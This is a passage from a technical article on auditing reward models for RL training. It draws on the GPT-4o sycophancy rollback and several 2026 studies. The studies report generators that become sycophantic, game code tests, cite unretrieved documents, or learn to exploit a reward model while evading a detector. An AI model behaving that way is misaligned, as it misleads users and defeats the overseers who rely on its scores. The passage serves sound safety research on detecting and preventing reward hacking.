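Even best-of-64 raises invented quotations to only 1.9% of responses in the trial, but it is much weaker than the planned training, shifting the output by a KL divergence of at most 3.2. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimal generator under reinforcement learning has a divergence of s² / (2β²), which is 12.5 here. Best-of-N would need about 730,000 draws to match it. The earlier formula for prevalence predicts that quotations would reach about 45% of responses at β = 0.2. A small increase in the trial therefore doesn't show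 that a rare but strongly rewarded attribute will stay rare after training.

The share of answers with confident phrasing barely changes, although the reward model rewards it. In this generator, 46% of hedged answers contain padding but only 6% of confident ones do, so the reward for padding cancels out the reward for confidence. After the developer retrains the reward model to stop rewarding padding and quotations, confident phrasing rises by 5, 9 and 12 points at the three values of N. Testing a second generator that padded confident and hedged answers equally often would have revealed the problem before the retraining, because confident phrasing would have risen by about 11 points at N = 64.

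The developer had set a limit of 5 points for drift in confidence. Raising β to 1 would keep the drift to about 5 points, but it would cut the expected gain in average score from about 5 points to 1. A second repair, aimed at confidence, is therefore worth trying before the developer settles for weaker optimisation. The developer then has to rerun the trial, because the second repair can have side effects too.

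### Limits to fix before seeing the results

No formula gives the 5-point limit on confidence, so the developer has to choose it, along with the smallest effect worth acting on, the acceptable loss of quality, the highest acceptable predicted prevalence of faults such as invented quotations, and the number of failed repairs that justifies rejection. These choices depend on how much harm a habit does. The people responsible for the product's behaviour should make them, ideally with someone who represents its users. The team that built the reward model can advise, but it has an interest in seeing the model pass.

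A statistician should then check that the audit is large enough to enforce the limits. With 500 prompts, the prevalence of a common attribute at N = 64 has a margin of error of up to about 4.4 points, so a limit much tighter than 5 points would need more prompts. Everyone should agree on the limits in writing before anyone scores a response, because it's easy to justify a 7-point drift once the other results look good.

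OpenAI faced that kind of decision before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Besides the offline evaluations and the small user trial, its review included safety evaluations and sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no agreed rule for weighing that impression against good numbers, and it launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later said was wrong.

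OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, so the company lacked only a measurement of it. The changes in the update had also looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An audit of the new thumbs-up signal alone could therefore have missed the size of the problem. The auditor has to test the whole reward with the weights that training will use.

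OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday. By Sunday its sycophancy was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It then promised to treat behaviour and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. OpenAI published no measurements of the reward, so its explanation remains an early assessment. Tests on edited pairs of responses would probably have revealed a reward for agreement. They would have been less likely to reveal the effects of user memory, which OpenAI says made sycophancy worse in some cases.

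### An audit followed by training with both rewards

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on a reward and then trained with it. The reward was a formula for scoring agents that search a collection of documents and answer with citations. It combined the quality of the answer and its evidence with penalties for faults such as unnecessary searches. The researchers edited one field of a recorded search at a time and checked whether the edited record scored at least as high as the original. Because the records are structured, these edits cause no off-target changes.

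The original reward penalised records with deleted searches or non-existent citations. It was less reliable at penalising citations of real documents that the agent had never retrieved. Across 593 questions, the edited record scored at least as high as the original 6.7% of the time when the researchers chose the highest-scoring of up to eight substitutes.

They then tried all eight combinations of three extra penalties. A penalty of 1.2 points for citing an unretrieved document reduced the observed failure rate to zero, and the other two penalties added nothing. With zero failures in 593 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n)).

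A larger bundle of penalties did worse, with a failure rate of 3.4%. In one case, the false citation raised the original reward by 0.81 points. The new penalty subtracted 1.2, which should have been enough to offset this. But the bundle also penalised citations that the benchmark's annotators had not listed as evidence, and the edit happened to remove one of these, which added back 0.8. The edited record therefore scored 0.41 points higher than the unedited one. Because adding penalties can bring back a fault that a single penalty had fixed, the auditor should rerun the earlier tests after every addition.

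Liu and colleagues next trained two generators that differed only in the new penalty. They had decided beforehand that the repaired reward must not lower accuracy by more than two percentage points, and they required the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 | Yes |
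| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +1.6 | −2.0 to 5.1 | Yes |
| MuSiQue | −0.8 | −3.5 to 2.0 | No |

2WikiMultiHopQA passed narrowly, with an interval starting at −1.95. With 256 questions, the MuSiQue test couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points, but this doesn't show that the repair did harm.

Citation precision rose by 2.0 points on average, but it's hard to attribute the gain to the penalty, because only 18 of the 58,368 responses in the repaired run triggered it. Those 18 fell into seven groups. The algorithm compares responses within a group, so the penalty cancelled out in the two groups where every response had the fault. With one run for each reward, the gain could be ordinary variation between runs. The generator also almost never made this mistake under the original reward. The audit had found a real fault in the scoring, but checking first how often the mistake occurred would have shown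 that it was a low priority for this training run.

### Safeguards against faults found by training

Other developers find a reward model's faults by training against it first. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes between images. When the team optimised an image generator against that reward alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They added rewards for including what the prompt asked for and, when the user wanted strict adherence, for leaving out unwanted extras. This raised the generator's win rate against its untrained version from 50.7% to 64.2%, with a language model as the judge.

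The researchers then reviewed 205 failures of this improved generator and found two recurring faults. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt specified another style. They built a detector for each and used it as a veto. With z for the preference score relative to the batch average, and v = 1 when a detector finds a fault, the new score is

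z − v · max(z, 0).

Under the veto, a faulty image that scored 2 gets 0, and one that scored −1 keeps its score. An image without the fault gets no bonus. When the researchers instead rewarded the generator for passing the detectors, its win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% under the veto. They argue that a bonus gives the generator something new to exploit.

The veto didn't improve the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without it, but it raised clean text's share of the generator's wins from 3% to 9%. Averaging the weights of the two generators gave the highest win rate, 66.0%. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the small differences may be noise. The gap between the veto and the bonus is large, though, and also appeared with a second preference model.

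### Audits that continue during training

A repair before training deals with the faults the auditor has found, while the generator goes on looking for others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a second model to watch for them. One language model learned to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without detection. Meanwhile, a small classifier learned to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal representation. In the real training run, the classifier estimated the probability A that each response was genuine, and the generator received

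r(x, y) × A^γ,

where γ sets the severity. At γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the third column, the developer used the exploits once, to retrain the reward model before training the generator.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | Classifier during training |
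|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length of summaries (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games its tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model prevented much of the damage, and the classifier prevented more. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the generator finding ways around a one-time repair. The classifier may also have worked better because its input, the reward model's internal state, was more informative. It therefore can't be used with reward models that a developer can access only through an interface. The multiplication also assumes that scores are positive. If a flagged response had a score of −2, multiplication would move it up towards zero and so reward the response for being flagged. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a developer would have to set it deliberately.

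Sometimes a reliable check exists but costs too much to run on every response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to ration one. Their generators wrote programs that earned reward by passing a cheap test, and some passed without solving the problem. They trained with GRPO. If k of the K responses to a prompt pass, the boost for each one that passes is

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)].

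In a group of 16 responses, a single pass gets a boost of 3.75, but if eight pass, each gets 0.97. A false pass therefore does the most damage when few other responses pass, so the researchers checked those groups first. They also gave each cheat they found a reward of −2.5, which is as far below the 0.5 for an ordinary failure as the 3.5 for a pass is above it.

About a quarter of responses involved cheating when the experiment began. Checking a third of the passes in this order cut cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order took about twice as many checks and left cheating at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% with no checks. Checking only a tenth of the passes failed even in the better order.

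Before training, the researchers also calculated whether the average update would push the generator towards cheating or away from it. The direction of that push correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded predictions in advance. Li and colleagues did not compare this with a simpler forecast, and the size of the push did not reliably rank the methods. Still, the results are encouraging evidence that measurements on the starting generator can forecast the outcome of a training run.

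### Whether it is simpler to train and watch

A developer might skip the audit, train the generator, and stop if something goes wrong. For small models, this doesn't take much compute. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours in total, or 28 per run, and produced an average of about 59,000 responses each. A best-of-64 trial with 500 prompts and two generators needs 64,000 responses, so it saves little or nothing on generation, although it avoids updating the model. The edits are cheap by comparison. At *RATE*'s prices, double rewrites of 500 responses for 20 attributes would cost about $24.

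Repeating an audit takes less work than repeating a training run. After a repair to the reward model, the auditor can rescore the same 64,000 responses, whereas watching for reward hacking during training requires a new run. One run may also be a poor guide to the next. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheat. When they used five real runs to predict the median onset in other runs with the same settings, the error was 23.5%.

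Their alternative, a simulator, had an error of 11.3%. It tracks the probability that a response to each prompt will be correct, cheating or neither, and learns from a few small runs how training changes those probabilities. Ten runs of the smaller model were enough to forecast the results of eight new training set-ups for the larger one. In the experiments, a higher initial rate of cheating did not always lead to an earlier onset, because the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt also mattered. An auditor should therefore treat prevalence as one input to a forecast. The simulator needs a detector for the cheating, so it can't forecast a kind of cheating that nobody has identified.

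Monitoring during training can also miss changes in attributes it doesn't measure. Li and colleagues tracked cheating and correctness, but a drift in length showed up only in other records. An audit can identify an attribute to monitor before it becomes common, and can show which part of the reward to repair.

Training, however, exposes behaviour that editing existing responses would not suggest, such as the one-sentence answer that received the maximum score from a process reward model. It can also reveal habits that spread between tasks. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a model learned to exploit rewards only on programming tasks, but its sycophancy rate also rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

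A developer who can do both an audit and a short training run should audit first, then measure the same attributes at regular intervals during the run. The developer can compare these measurements with the best-of-N trial's forecast at the same KL divergence. If confidence has risen by 15 points where the trial predicted 2, the developer should pause and repeat the audit on the generator's current responses.
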